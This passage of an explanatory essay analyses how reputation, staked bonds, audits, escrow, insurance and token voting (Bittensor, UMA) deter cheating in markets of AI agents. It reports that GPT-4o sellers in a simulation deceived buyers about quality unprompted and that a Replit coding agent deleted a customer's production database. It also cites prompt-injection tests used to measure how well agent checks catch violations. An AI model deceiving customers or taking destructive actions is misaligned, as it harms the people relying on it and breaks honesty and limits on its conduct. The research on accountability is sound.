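The first situation gave similar results with two other models. Cooperation rose from 10% to 95% with Qwen3 Plus and from 25% to 95% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The effect is large, but the agents' instructions probably contributed to it. Ren and colleagues told half of the agents to be altruistic and the other half to be self-interested. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (February 2026), a study of gossip among entirely self-interested agents, criticises RepuNet for including the altruists. RepuNet also repeatedly prompts agents to reflect on their own reputations, while the comparison group gets no such prompts, so some of the improvement may come from the prompting.

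In RepuNet, agents wrote their own gossip and could have lied, but no one instructed them to lie or collude. In the energy-saving scheme, about 90% of the gossip was positive. Ren and colleagues measured the gossip's tone but not its accuracy, so they cannot tell how much of the praise was deserved. Every agent also kept the same name throughout, so whitewashing was impossible. The experiment shows that reputation can support cooperation when identities are fixed and ratings are mostly sincere, but many open agent markets do not meet these conditions.

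In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (May 2026), Lei, Nguyen and colleagues simulated a market that gives sellers more room to cheat. Sellers privately choose the quality of their goods and can advertise them as better than they are. Buyers see the real quality only after they pay, and their ratings become public after a delay. With ratings alone, the GPT-4o sellers exploited the hidden quality and delayed ratings without being told to. Human sellers can behave similarly. Lei and colleagues cite Cabral and Hortaçsu's finding that negative feedback about eBay sellers rose by 44% before the sellers left the site.

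Lei and colleagues then let sellers back their claims with a deposit, which they called a warrant. Suppose an item advertised as good sells for $10, and costs $6 to make well or $2 to make badly. An honest sale earns $4 and a dishonest one earns $8. If the seller has deposited $9 and the buyer successfully challenges the claim, the dishonest sale loses $1 instead. Deposits reduced deception in the simulation, but a justified challenge always succeeds there, unlike in the freight example.

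## Staked bonds: when an agent gains more by cheating than by staying honest

A $9 deposit can outweigh the gain from cheating on a single $10 sale. An established seller also has future income to lose, but it may be able to steal from all its customers at once and return under a new name. Gatta and colleagues built their model to compare these amounts and work out when a market needs bonds as well as reputations.

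In the model, a seller's reputation determines v, the volume of business that customers entrust to it in each period. These quantities then decide whether cheating pays:

- θ is the share of the volume that the seller can steal.
- f is the share that it earns as a fee if it stays honest.
- κR is the cost of re-entering the market after cheating.
- κS is the bond the seller loses if it cheats, as a share of volume.
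- a is the cost per period of tying up each dollar of the bond.
- β is the discount factor, or what a dollar next period is worth today.

An honest seller earns fv in the current period and pays aκSv to keep its bond locked up. A cheat takes θv, loses κSv and pays κR. If the seller spends nothing on quality, cheating therefore brings in more this period when

[θ − f − κS(1 − a)]v − κR > 0

Any spending on quality makes honesty more expensive, which increases the temptation to cheat. The condition leaves out everything that happens afterwards, including that an honest seller still has its reputation next period while a cheat has to start again with less business.

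A better reputation gives the seller more future fees to lose by cheating, but it also raises v, and so the amount the seller can steal today.

### A seller with $1,000 of business a month

Suppose a freight-data seller takes $1,000 a month in prepayments. (These numbers are illustrative and do not come from Gatta and colleagues.) It can either steal half of the money or deliver the data and keep 5%. It values a dollar next month at 90 cents today. If it cheats, it returns under a new name with only $100 of business a month. For simplicity, reputations otherwise stay fixed and quality costs nothing.

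An honest agent earns $50 a month. With a monthly discount factor of 0.9, that steady income is worth $500 today, because 1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … = 10.

| | Re-entry costs $50, no bond | Re-entry costs $20, no bond | Re-entry costs $20, 20% bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| First theft, after costs | $450 | $480 | $280 |
| Value of the new identity | $45 | $270 | $90 |
| **Cheating, total** | **$495** | **$750** | **$370** |
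| **Staying honest** | **$500** | **$500** | **$460** |

When re-entry costs $50, an agent with a new identity gains nothing by stealing another $50, because it would spend all of it on the next identity. It earns more by staying honest and making $5 a month. When re-entry costs $20, the agent can steal $50 every month, buy a new identity each time and keep $30. Making re-entry $30 cheaper therefore raises the value of cheating by $255.

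A 20% bond makes honesty the better choice for the established seller again. The seller deposits $200, which reduces its income by $4 a month at a capital cost of 2% a month. A bond of about 15% of volume would be enough. The one-period condition alone would require about 44%, about three times as much capital, because it ignores the fees the seller gives up by leaving.

A 20% bond still does not deter the new identity. With $100 of business, it clears $10 a month by cheating and $4.60 by being honest, and deterring it would take a bond of about 26%. The example probably overstates this problem, because a real newcomer could also build up its business by staying honest.

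### What happens when reputation changes slowly

Gatta and colleagues derive an exact formula for the limiting case in which new evidence does not change a reputation, and show that its results also hold when reputations change very slowly. Without a bond, a thief gains θ from each extra dollar of monthly business, while an honest seller earns f/(1 − β) from it in lifetime fees. If θ is larger, a better reputation increases the gain from cheating. In the example both amounts are 50 cents, so a seller with $10,000 of business would gain the same $250 by cheating as one with $1,000.

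With a bond, temptation rises with reputation if this quantity is positive and falls if it is negative:

(θ − κS)(1 − β) − f + aκS

A larger bond lowers it as long as a is less than 1 − β. In the example, a is 2% and 1 − β is 10%, so adding a bond makes a growing reputation deter cheating. If capital costs more than that, raising the bond can make cheating more tempting for sellers with a lot of business. Gatta and colleagues show that, in the limiting case, this never makes an honest seller cheat if a is below f. They leave open what happens when the bond costs an honest seller more than its whole fee.

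In the paper's numerical section, a seller can steal 70% of its volume or earn 6% by staying honest, and a new identity starts with 1% of the maximum business. Under the formula, with a discount factor of 0.9 and no bond, cheating is worthwhile only for sellers with more than about 45% of the maximum, so only large sellers steal, as in exit fraud. With a capital cost of 3%, a 10% bond deters sellers of every size.

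Gatta and colleagues solved the full model by computer for reputations that change faster. The range of reputations at which cheating was profitable generally shrank when bonds were larger or agents valued future income more. The simple formula was accurate when each period's evidence counted for 0.1% of a reputation, but became less accurate as that share rose towards 20%. In the score that Chiu and colleagues use, the latest job eventually counts for about 13%, so for a score like that the formula is a better guide to the direction of an effect than to the size of bond needed.

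Cheating is more attractive if the seller can keep part of its record than if it has to start again. The proof of this holds the value of future business fixed, but the computer solutions generally agreed with it. In Chiu and colleagues' score, a seller that fails one job completely after ten perfect ones still ranks well above a newcomer, so if a proven theft counts as just another failed job, the thief doesn't need a new name. A market should therefore cancel a thief's record instead of averaging the theft into it.

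A bond also makes extra business less profitable for honest sellers, which gives them less reason to spend money on quality. Gatta and colleagues therefore recommend the smallest bond that prevents cheating. They did not fit their theory to data from any market, so the 10% and 45% above are not estimates for real agents.

### Cheating that nobody catches

In this model, a seller that cheats always loses its bond. Suppose instead that customers catch only half of the thefts in the $1,000 example, and that a seller who escapes keeps its name, its customers and its bond. The bond would then have to rise from 15% of volume to about 64%, more than the seller could steal in any one month.

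Qazi (2026), in *A Repeated-Game Framework for Incentives in Decentralized Infrastructure Protocols*, gives a general rule for imperfect detection. Qazi, who works at the venture firm Volt Capital, studies networks in which individuals provide services such as data storage with their own hardware. The network audits each provider, and one that fails loses its bond and drops to a lower reputation tier with lower pay. In simplified notation, honesty pays if

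B + L ≥ G / (c − h)

where B is the bond, L is the future income that a provider loses with its reputation and G is what it gains by cheating. The audit fails a cheat with probability c and an honest provider with probability h. The rule has to hold for the most tempting way of cheating that is open to the provider.

For example, the freight provider saves $10 a month by cancelling its data feed. If 25% of cheats and 5% of honest providers fail an audit, the bond and the lost income must total at least $50 to offset that saving. If the market audits each provider in only one month out of ten, they must total at least $500. If cheats and honest providers fail audits at the same rate, no bond is large enough. Qazi considers this problem hardest for computing work, including running AI models, because the output of a cheaper substitute can look like the output the buyer paid for.

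The more reputation a provider loses by cheating, the smaller the bond a market needs. *AME* (2026), a framework for dividing income among contributors to generative AI, reaches the same conclusion even if undetected cheats keep their full reputation. But the lost income deters a provider only if honest providers earn enough for the loss to matter, so a market that wants a smaller bond must offer higher rewards.

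*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on how much misconduct automatic checks can detect. In its system, a provider makes promises that software can check, such as emailing only people on a list, and deposits money in a smart contract. Software records the agent's actions and sends the user signed fingerprints of the record, which expose later changes. A user who suspects a broken promise files a claim and puts up a small bond. A trusted verifier checks the record, and the contract pays the user if the claim is valid. The user also wins if the provider doesn't hand over the record within three days.

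The researchers applied these checks to recorded runs from three tests of AI agents. The checks caught at least one violation in 63.6% of the 709 runs that contained any. The share rose to 79.8% when agents logged more information, such as the user's explicit approval of an action.

These totals may overstate how well the system would work in practice. More than half of the violations came from a prompt-injection test, for which the researchers could write promises aimed at known attacks, such as a ban on sending one particular phishing link. A real provider would not know the link in advance. In simulated customer service, the checks caught only 18% of the runs with violations, or 60% with better logging.

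They wrongly flagged about 2% of the clean customer-service runs. Qazi's rule would then require the bond and the lost income to be about six times the gain from cheating, or a little under twice the gain with better logging. A seller trying to hide its misconduct would probably be harder to catch than these agents. The system also depends on the provider installing the recording software honestly, which the seller of invented freight rates would have no reason to do.

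### Honest mistakes

A bond also punishes honest sellers whenever a check is wrong. Over all three tests, Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues' system wrongly flagged about 7% of the clean runs. In one of those runs, a user asked the agent to email hotel details to his wife and gave it her address. The system treated this as a violation because her address was not on the list of approved recipients.

In the audit example, an honest freight provider with a $50 bond fails 5% of its monthly audits and loses an average of $2.50 a month. If the market audits a tenth as often and raises the bond to $500, the average loss is the same, but a single failed audit costs $500. Some honest providers would leave, and cheats who expect not to be caught would have less competition.

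Some systems penalise disagreement itself. In *TRUST* (2026), a framework for decentralised AI services, human auditors vote on an AI system's work, and those who vote against the consensus may lose part of their stake. The risk is higher for auditors with a low reputation. An auditor who notices an error that the others have missed can therefore lose money for being right, and has a reason to vote with the majority next time. (Who should rule on a forfeiture is a separate problem.)

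### Losses larger than the bond

A bond deters a seller if it outweighs what the seller expects to gain by cheating, but a bond that size may not cover the customer's loss, which can be much larger. If a seller makes up a rate and sells it to the importer for one cent, the seller gains less than a cent, but the importer might rely on the rate and sign a shipping contract that loses $5,000. In Gatta and colleagues' model, a seller can never take more than the business entrusted to it, so the model leaves out such losses.

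Many losses are also accidents that benefit nobody. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues mention a coding agent from the company Replit that deleted a customer's production database in 2025. A bond could have helped pay for the damage and given Replit a reason to test its agent more carefully, even though there was no theft to deter. The same researchers note that the 2025 business terms of OpenAI and Anthropic limit each company's liability to twelve months of fees, with some exceptions. So a customer who pays $100 a month could normally recover no more than $1,200, however much damage the agent did.

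A bond may also have to cover many customers at once. Suppose ten importers have each prepaid $100 to a seller with a $200 bond. Cheating one of them costs the seller more than it gains, but cheating all ten brings in $1,000 and still costs only the $200 bond. In Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues' system, one reserve covers every customer who relies on a given promise. If a faulty update harms all of them on the same day, the first claims may empty the reserve, and the remaining claims wait until the provider adds money.

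The provider can even empty the reserve itself by posing as a customer, making its own agent break a promise and collecting the payouts before real customers can file claims. Customers can check the balance on the blockchain before each job, but the money may be gone by the time they need it. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues observe that a provider can do this only once, because everyone can see the empty reserve and the provider's reputation suffers. That makes it a form of exit fraud, which the bond was supposed to prevent.

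Some blockchain systems use one stake to secure several services in order to save capital, a practice known as restaking. *How much should you pay for restaking security?* (2024) shows that when two services rely on the same operator's stake, attacking both at once becomes more profitable. In an example from *Robust Restaking Networks* (2024), a service has twice as much stake behind it as an attacker could gain but is still unsafe, because some of that stake also secures other services. A market for agents could avoid this by setting aside a separate part of the bond for each open order, much as AgentValve reserves trust for each payment, but sellers would then have to deposit more.

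### Who can afford a bond

The 20% bond in the first example costs the seller $4 a month if its capital costs 2% a month. A seller that has to borrow at 10% a month pays $20, which is 40% of its $50 fee. A seller that has only $20 and cannot borrow must turn away business above $100 a month, however good its data is.

Losing a bond to a false claim also hurts poorer sellers more. A $200 loss costs the seller more than four months of income. A large company can replace the money the same day, while a hobbyist may have to close. Qazi's model leaves out this difference because it assumes that every provider can replace a lost bond immediately. Qazi acknowledges that making re-entry more expensive for cheats probably raises the barrier for honest newcomers too. Friedman and Resnick found the same problem with entry fees.

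Gatta and colleagues suggest paying sellers a return on their bonds, or accepting bonds in tokens that have few other uses. Either would lower the cost of locking up the money, but a seller would still need the money to post the bond. A token with few other uses may also be worth little by the time a defrauded customer receives it.

### Escrow and rising limits

Another approach is to leave the seller less to steal. With escrow, a third party holds the buyer's payment and releases it after delivery. Suppose this reduces the share that the $1,000-a-month seller can steal from 50% to 30%. Cheating is then worth $370, exactly as with the 20% bond, but honesty is worth $500 instead of $460 because the seller has no deposit to finance. (It may have to wait longer for its payment, which also has a cost.)

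Escrow works best when the buyer can quickly check what it received, which the importer cannot do with freight rates. For a year of data at $2,000, the escrow could at least release the money in monthly instalments, so a seller who disappears takes about $167 instead of the full amount.

Escrow does not help when an agent needs the customer's money to do the job. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants an agent to change $10 into Canadian dollars for a $2 fee. The fee can stay in escrow until someone confirms the exchange, but the agent needs the $10 first.

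Limits that rise with a seller's record also make starting again less attractive. In the first example, suppose re-entry costs $20, there is no bond, and newcomers may take only $40 a month instead of $100. A seller with a new identity can then steal $20, just enough to pay for the next identity. Cheating is now worth $498 to the established seller, less than the $500 from honesty. The limit requires no deposit, but it cuts honest newcomers' earnings from $5 to $2 a month until their limit rises.

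Raising limits is safer if the market keeps checking its most trusted sellers. *The Trust Fabric* (2025) proposes fewer operating constraints for trusted agents and more scrutiny for less trusted ones. This saves effort, but fewer checks may increase the share of its business that a trusted agent can steal. If that share, θ, and the agent's business, v, both rise with reputation, the gain from exit fraud grows faster than the business.

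### Insurance

Insurance can cover losses larger than one seller's deposit, and it replaces the deposit with a regular payment. Suppose a poor but honest seller has a 1% chance each month of causing a $200 loss. An insurer that expects to pay out $2 a month might charge $3, so the seller would no longer need $200 in savings. Hua, Peng and colleagues point to a similar arrangement in construction, where a surety company guarantees that the contractor will finish the job.

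They propose an Agentic Risk Standard that would bring such guarantees to AI agents. In their example, an underwriter charges Andy 20 cents, requires the agent to deposit $1 and promises to repay Andy's loss up to an agreed limit. If the agent steals the $10, it loses its deposit and misses out on the $2 fee, so it still comes out $7 ahead. Andy gets his money back, but the small deposit does not deter the agent. The underwriter takes the loss and therefore has to judge beforehand whether the agent is honest, which is the problem that the buyer started with. It may be better at this than Andy because it sees many more transactions. (Some of the researchers work for t54.ai and Virtuals, companies that build services for trade between agents.)

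Insurers still have little experience to base their prices on. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) reports that most of their exposure to AI agents is "silent", meaning it comes from policies, such as cyber and general liability insurance, that were not written with agents in mind. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at the Lloyd's insurance market thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately, but only one in five businesses reported mature oversight of autonomous agents. Agents also change too quickly for past claims to be a good guide, so the report recommends testing agents before insuring them.

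*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) finds a similar gap in earlier proposals for agent insurance and stakes, which explain who pays and how to settle claims but not how to estimate the losses from an agent's behaviour and the customer's situation. Without such estimates, an insurer has to charge careful and careless sellers similar premiums, which gives careful sellers a reason to go without insurance and careless ones little reason to improve.

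According to *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), companies that can watch agents in real time are best placed to price this risk, and they can also step in to reduce it. These may be AI companies rather than traditional insurers. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, launched an insured voice agent in February 2026. A company that both sells the agent and holds the records would have a conflict of interest when a customer files a claim.

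Private insurance may not be enough for the most extreme harms, such as the collapse of critical infrastructure. For these, *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests a mutual insurer owned by the leading AI developers, government guarantees, and catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a disaster happens.

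## Bittensor and UMA: when the largest stakeholders decide

A bond deters cheating only if someone can rule that the seller has forfeited it, and someone must also assign scores. On an open network with no operator, token holders can make these decisions by voting, and those with more tokens get more votes. Bittensor uses such votes to score AI services, and UMA uses them to settle disputes.

Bittensor is a blockchain network that pays for AI services in its own token, TAO. It consists of subnets, each a market for one service, such as translation or data storage. Providers, which Bittensor calls miners, do the work. Validators score it, and each validator's scores count in proportion to the tokens staked with it. Other holders can add tokens to a validator's stake in return for part of its income. All payments come from newly created tokens, which *Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025)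 reports were split at the time 41% to providers, 41% to validators and their backers, and 18% to the subnet's owner.

Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus* explains that the network votes because software cannot verify the quality of a generated text or image, although it can prove that a provider stored a file and can check many computations by repeating them. Different validators may also test a provider with different tasks. For both reasons, honest validators will disagree, and colluding ones can present their bias as a difference of opinion.

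### How Yuma consensus cuts a score

Each validator divides a total score of 1 among the providers in its subnet. Let W_ij be the score that validator i gives provider j, and S_i the validator's share of the stake. For each provider, the network calculates a ceiling:

c_j = the highest score w for which validators with W_ij ≥ w hold at least κ of the stake

It cuts every score above the ceiling down to c_j and leaves lower scores alone. The provider's pay is then proportional to

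R_j = Σ S_i × min(W_ij, c_j)

According to Bittensor's *kappa*, the threshold κ is one half by default, and a subnet's owner cannot change it.

Suppose a freight-data subnet has two providers, one with a real feed and one that invents its rates. The honest validators give the real feed 0.9 and the invented rates 0.1. A colluding group of validators runs the dishonest provider, gives it 1 and gives its rival 0. (These numbers are illustrative, and the last row assumes the full penalty for scoring above the ceiling.)

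| | Group holds 45% of the stake | Group holds 55% of the stake |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling for the dishonest provider | 0.1 | 1 |
| Ceiling for the honest provider | 0.9 | 0 |
| Dishonest provider's share of provider pay | 17% | 100% |
| Group's share of validator pay | 8% | 92% |

If the group holds 45% of the stake, the network cuts its score from 1 to 0.1, because only the group supports a score above 0.1 and it holds less than half the stake. If the group holds 55%, its score of 1 stands. It can also block any score above 0 for the honest provider, which has the real feed, because only 45% of the stake now supports one. The network cuts the honest validators' score for that provider from 0.9 to 0, and the provider earns nothing.

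The 45% group withholds its score from the rival, which earns its own provider slightly more than the 10% it would have received if everyone had scored honestly. But the group loses more as a validator, because validators earn by backing the providers that the network pays, and the network disregards the part of a score above the ceiling. If providers and validators receive equal pools, cheating cuts the group's total pay by more than half at 45% and nearly triples it at 55%.

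Bittensor calls the penalty for validators "slashing", but the formulas reduce only a validator's income and leave its staked tokens in place. The stake therefore mainly measures voting power.

Bittensor's promise of "long-term network honesty" assumes that honest validators hold most of the stake. Even then, cheating is easier to hide when validators disagree. In Bittensor's simulations, honest participants with 60% of the stake had to supply 60% of the network's value to keep their share of the stake when validators on the same side gave identical scores, and 73% when individual scores typically varied by 40% of their average.

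### Copied scores

A validator earns the most in a given round by matching the consensus. The scores are public, so it can copy the latest consensus instead of testing providers. *Weight Copying in Bittensor* (2024), a working paper from Opentensor, the organisation behind Bittensor, reports that some validators did this and sometimes earned more than those who tested providers themselves.

Copying also weakens the vote. Suppose validators with 55% of the stake copy the last consensus, and a freight provider with a score of 0.9 cancels its feed. The other validators notice and lower their scores for the provider, but the copiers' 0.9 still has majority support, so the ceiling stays at 0.9 and the copiers copy it again. The honest validators earn less because they scored the provider lower, even though they were right.

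Bittensor's response is to hide new scores until they are out of date, a method called commit-reveal. In the current version, described in Bittensor's *Commit Reveal*, a validator submits its scores and the network encrypts them so that nobody, including the validator, can read them until a set time. The network then decrypts the scores automatically and uses them to calculate pay. In an earlier version, validators had to reveal their scores themselves, so they could look at everyone else's first and withhold their own if revealing them would lose them money.

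Opentensor tested the idea on past data from 30 subnets by adding a simulated validator that held 5% of the stake and always copied the latest visible consensus. With a long enough delay, the copier earned less per token than the median validator in 20 subnets. Its return never fell more than 18% below the median, the point at which it would have earned more by delegating its tokens to another validator and paying the usual commission. The comparison also leaves out what a copier saves by not testing anything, so copying probably remained attractive even in some of those 20 subnets.

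Commit-reveal is off by default, and each subnet's owner decides whether to turn it on. It deters copying only if scores change during the delay. A freight provider that is equally good every week gets the same score every week, so last week's score is as useful to a copier as today's. Longer delays also make newcomers wait longer for their first scores, and a subnet may remove them before those scores count.

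Opentensor also suggests occasionally giving validators a task with a known answer, but leaves this for future work. If this happens in one round out of a hundred, the penalty for failing must be roughly a hundred times what a validator gains by cheating in one round. Qazi's rule for audits follows the same logic.

### Who held the stake

Lui and Sun, who work at FLock.io, measured how close real subnets were to the 55% case. They collected 6.7 million daily records of 121,567 wallets in all 64 subnets, from March 2023 to 12 February 2025. In the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held 90% of the stake and received 24% of the rewards. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets together held a 51% majority of the stake.

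These figures include providers' wallets, most of which have little stake. Among validators alone, the richest 1% still held 66% of the stake in the median subnet. One person may control several large wallets, which would make collusion easier than the figures suggest. A large validator may also be voting with tokens from many backers, who can move them if they notice it cheating.

Lui and Sun also conclude that Bittensor rewards stake much more than quality. Providers' pay had a correlation of 0.5 to 0.8 with their stake, but only 0.1 to 0.3 with their "performance". This evidence is weaker than it looks, because they measure performance by the network's trust score, which is the share of a provider's score that remains after the cut. The trust score depends on how much validators agree, so a bad provider that they all rate equally badly has perfect trust. In the example with a 55% group,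 the seller of invented rates would have a trust score of 1, and the provider with the real feed would have 0.

Another possible explanation for the link between providers' stakes and their pay is that successful providers left their earnings staked, since the pay formula does not include a provider's own stake. Validators' pay does depend directly on their stake, and the correlation between the two was 0.8 to 0.95.

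To prevent a few wallets from controlling a subnet, Lui and Sun propose capping each wallet's counted stake at the 88th percentile. The richest 12% of wallets would then count as if they each held only as much as the wallet at that point. In their data, the cap raised the share of wallets needed for a majority from 1–2% to about 20%. But this result assumes holders would leave their tokens where they were. A holder with a million tokens could divide them among a hundred wallets and regain most of its votes, unless extra wallets were expensive or the network verified who owned them.

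### What later upgrades changed

Bittensor changed its rules the day after Lui and Sun's data end. Until then, the 64 largest validators had voted on how much new TAO each subnet received. FalconX's *State of Bittensor* notes that a much smaller group effectively decided, because these votes were also weighted by stake. Since February 2025, each subnet has had its own token, and at first the token's market price determined the subnet's share of new TAO. *The V431 Upgrade* (Arbos, 2026) describes the rule introduced in July 2026, which bases each share on the token's average price over time and reduces it for subnets that destroy part of their providers' pay.

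Traders' purchases, rather than the largest validators' votes, now determine how rewards are divided between subnets. Within a subnet, Yuma consensus still lowers each validator's score for a provider to the highest level backed by enough stake, which is half by default, so validators with a majority of the stake can promote their own provider. The concentration figures may have changed considerably, and Lui and Sun call for a new measurement.

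The July upgrade also let large token holders take over a subnet. A subnet's owner receives a share of its new tokens and controls settings such as commit-reveal. Under the current rule, a single account can become the owner of a subnet at least a year old by locking up the subnet's tokens. The account's "conviction", or locked tokens weighted by time, must exceed both 18% of the eligible tokens and the current owner's conviction. Taostats' *Runtime 447 (release v447)* confirms that this rule took effect on 14 August 2026. The previous version required only 10% and counted everyone's locked tokens towards the total.

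A challenger's conviction grows gradually. Its locked tokens reach about 63% of their full weight after 43 days, so a challenger that permanently locks 20% of the eligible tokens needs about 99 days to pass the threshold, and one that locks 30% needs about 39. The owner's locked tokens count in full immediately. An attentive owner with enough tokens can therefore always block a takeover, even if they run the subnet dishonestly.

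Bittensor's *Conviction Normalization* (2026) estimates what it would cost to buy the necessary tokens in each of 88 subnets. The median rose from 1,765 TAO under the previous version to 3,915 TAO. The tokens still cost less than 1,000 TAO in five subnets, compared with 23 before. In 21 others, too few tokens were for sale at any price.

Bittensor set the requirement at 18% to match the share of a subnet's new tokens that owners received at the time. The two no longer necessarily match, because an October 2026 release listed in Bittensor's *Network upgrades, in order* lets owners set their share anywhere from 0% to 33%. The reward for a takeover could therefore nearly double while the threshold stays the same.

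The same list includes a planned option called Null Consensus, with "highest-stake-validator miner incentives". This appears to mean that the largest validator's scores alone would decide providers' pay in subnets that choose the option. If so, a group would need only more stake than any other validator to control that pay, instead of half the total.

### The vote on Ukraine's minerals

UMA supplies smart contracts with information about events outside the blockchain, which they cannot access on their own. The prediction market Polymarket uses it to decide which bets have won. As Fortune (2024) explained, someone proposes an answer, and anyone can challenge it within two hours by posting a bond. The answer stands if nobody challenges it; otherwise, holders of the UMA token vote.

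In March 2025, a Polymarket question asked whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with Donald Trump before April. CoinDesk (2025) reports that the implied probability of "yes" rose from 9% to 100% between 24 and 25 March, although there was no official agreement. People had bet about $7 million on the question, and the bond for proposing an answer was $750.

UMA's token holders upheld the "yes" resolution after a challenge. CryptoSlate's *Polymarket faces backlash over resolving disputed $7 million Trump-Ukraine market* repeats a claim by the news service Wu Blockchain that one holder used three wallets to cast 5 million tokens, about 25% of the votes. If a simple majority decides, a holder with that share needs just over a third of the remaining votes to win.

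The holder could have made a large profit by betting as well as voting. If the purchase had not raised the price above 9 cents a share, $10,000 would have bought about 111,000 "yes" shares, each worth $1 after the vote. But the holder's share of the vote alone does not prove that the holder placed such a bet or voted dishonestly.

The result set Polymarket's users against UMA's. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds* reports that Polymarket acknowledged the outcome went against its users' expectations and its own clarification of the question, but still refused to give refunds. The published clarification therefore did not protect people who had relied on it.

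Polymarket Guide's *All Precedents* says a small group from the UMA community dominated discussions of how to interpret such questions until July 2025, when Polymarket publicly called for a more open process. Wider discussion may produce better arguments, but each token still carries the same number of votes.

This dispute concerned a prediction market, and no AI agent lost a bond, but a market for agents could use the same procedure. Token holders would vote on whether a freight provider had invented its rates, and a "yes" would transfer its bond to the customer. In both cases, a smart contract moves money based on the token holders' answer because it cannot check the fact itself. A large holder could profit from voting "yes" by posing as the customer or by selling freight data in competition with the provider.

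### When it pays to attack a vote

An attack on a vote pays if

G > C + L

where G is what the attacker gains from the false verdict, C is the cost of obtaining enough votes, and L is the loss in value of the tokens it holds. If the attacker buys tokens and can sell them again afterwards, C includes only the fees, the cost of financing and the amount by which its own trades move the price. Adding the full purchase price would count the same money twice.

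Suppose the holders of 100,000 tokens, worth $1 each, normally vote on whether freight providers should lose their bonds, and all of them vote honestly. An attacker needs slightly more than 100,000 extra tokens to outvote them. If buying and reselling those tokens costs 3%, C is $3,000. If the false verdict makes the price fall by 20%, L is $20,000. The attacker then needs to gain more than $23,000. One provider's $200 bond is far too small, but the attacker can use the same tokens to vote in many disputes at once, and 116 bonds would be enough.

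Several circumstances make an attack cheaper:

- Few holders vote. If only 50,000 tokens normally take part, the attacker needs half as many.
- The attacker already has the votes. A holder with 60,000 of the original 100,000 tokens has nothing to buy and loses $12,000 if the price falls by 20%.
- Nobody can tell that the verdict was false. The price then has no reason to fall, and 16 bonds would cover the $3,000.
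- The votes belong to someone else. A Bittensor validator votes with its backers' tokens as well as its own, so most of the loss may be theirs.

Const, a co-founder of Bittensor, cites this kind of loss to argue that hostile takeovers of subnets are unprofitable. According to TAO Daily, he says an attacker has to lock its tokens while everyone else can sell, so it would be left with tokens that have lost their value. Validators could also refuse to cooperate with the new owner. This is a good argument against an attacker that wants to profit from the subnet itself, but it is weaker against a competitor that wants to destroy the subnet, because the competitor may gain more from new customers than it loses on its tokens.

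A market can reduce the gain from manipulating a vote by limiting how much money any one vote decides. It could also destroy forfeited bonds instead of paying them to whoever complained. This would remove the profit from false claims, but it would leave real victims without compensation and would not stop a provider from voting to remove a rival.

### Named evaluators and challenge periods

A buyer and seller can avoid a token vote by naming a judge in advance. ERC-8183, another proposed standard for trade between agents, uses this approach for payments in escrow. In the discussion of a related proposal, *ERC-8259*, someone from the scoring service Agent Health Monitor explains that an identified evaluator applies its own published method and decides yes or no on the job. The importer could put $2,000 in escrow for a year of freight data and name an evaluator that compares the rates with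 carriers' invoices.

An attacker can't influence this evaluator by buying tokens, but can bribe it. If the evaluator earns $20 a job and the seller offers $500 for a false approval, the bribe equals its pay for 25 honest jobs. As with any other seller, the evaluator's reputation has to be worth more to it than what it would gain by cheating. Publishing the evaluation method helps because outsiders can repeat the evaluation and expose a false verdict, but it also lets the seller see exactly what it has to pass.

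If payment requires approval from two evaluators, a dishonest seller has to corrupt both, but either evaluator can also hold up payment to an honest seller. Agent Health Monitor, which sells such evaluations, reports that it and another service, ThoughtProof, shared the evaluation of two ERC-8183 jobs, swapping roles for the second.

If the correct result is reproducible, others can repeat the work instead of trusting an evaluator. A challenge period gives them time to do this before the result becomes final. A challenge in UMA leads to a vote, while one in AgentChain's system leads to a computing step that the contract itself can check. One honest challenger can defeat any number of dishonest ones in AgentChain's system because the outcome doesn't depend on who has more support.

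Someone still has to look for errors. Suppose repeating a job costs one cent and a successful challenger receives a $10 bond. If one job in 500 is false, a checker can expect to collect two cents per job, so it has a reason to continue. If checking reduces false results to one job in 2,000, the checker can expect only half a cent and stops, which makes cheating attractive again. To keep checkers working, the market would have to pay for checks directly or occasionally plant false results for them to find.

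### A shared threat list

ERC-8259, a draft by a developer known as ibonon, would let many smart contracts exclude an agent on the basis of shared warnings. Each agent has a reputation from 0 to 1,000 and can receive threat reports with levels from 0 (harmless) to 4 (confirmed malicious). The draft suggests these rules for contracts that deal with agents:

| Reputation and threat level | Result |
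|---|---|
| Reputation above 700 and threat level 0 or 1 | Allow |
| Reputation from 300 to 700 | Restrict |
| Reputation below 300, or threat level 3 or 4 | Reject |

If the seller of invented rates can get a level 3 report against the provider with the real feed, every contract that follows these rules will reject the honest provider, even if its reputation is 950. This is cheaper than outvoting honest token holders and could exclude the provider from many markets at once. The draft also doesn't specify how to treat an agent with a high reputation and a level 2 report. Contract developers would have to decide, and some would probably reject such agents as a precaution.

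The draft lists false threat reports as a risk. The defences under discussion include requiring several parties to sign important changes, limiting how quickly scores can change, and confiscating the stake of anyone who makes a malicious report. The signatories could be captured, as could the organisations that issue identities. Before a reporter's stake could be confiscated, someone would have to rule that the report was false, which again means choosing between a vote, an evaluator and a test that others can repeat.

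The rules also don't account for how much evidence supports a score. Agent Health Monitor recommends publishing a confidence level with each score, so that contracts can distinguish agents with little history from agents with a bad one. Threat reports could also include a confidence level. A contract could then lower an agent's spending limit after a single unconfirmed report, and reject the agent only after independent evaluators had examined the evidence.
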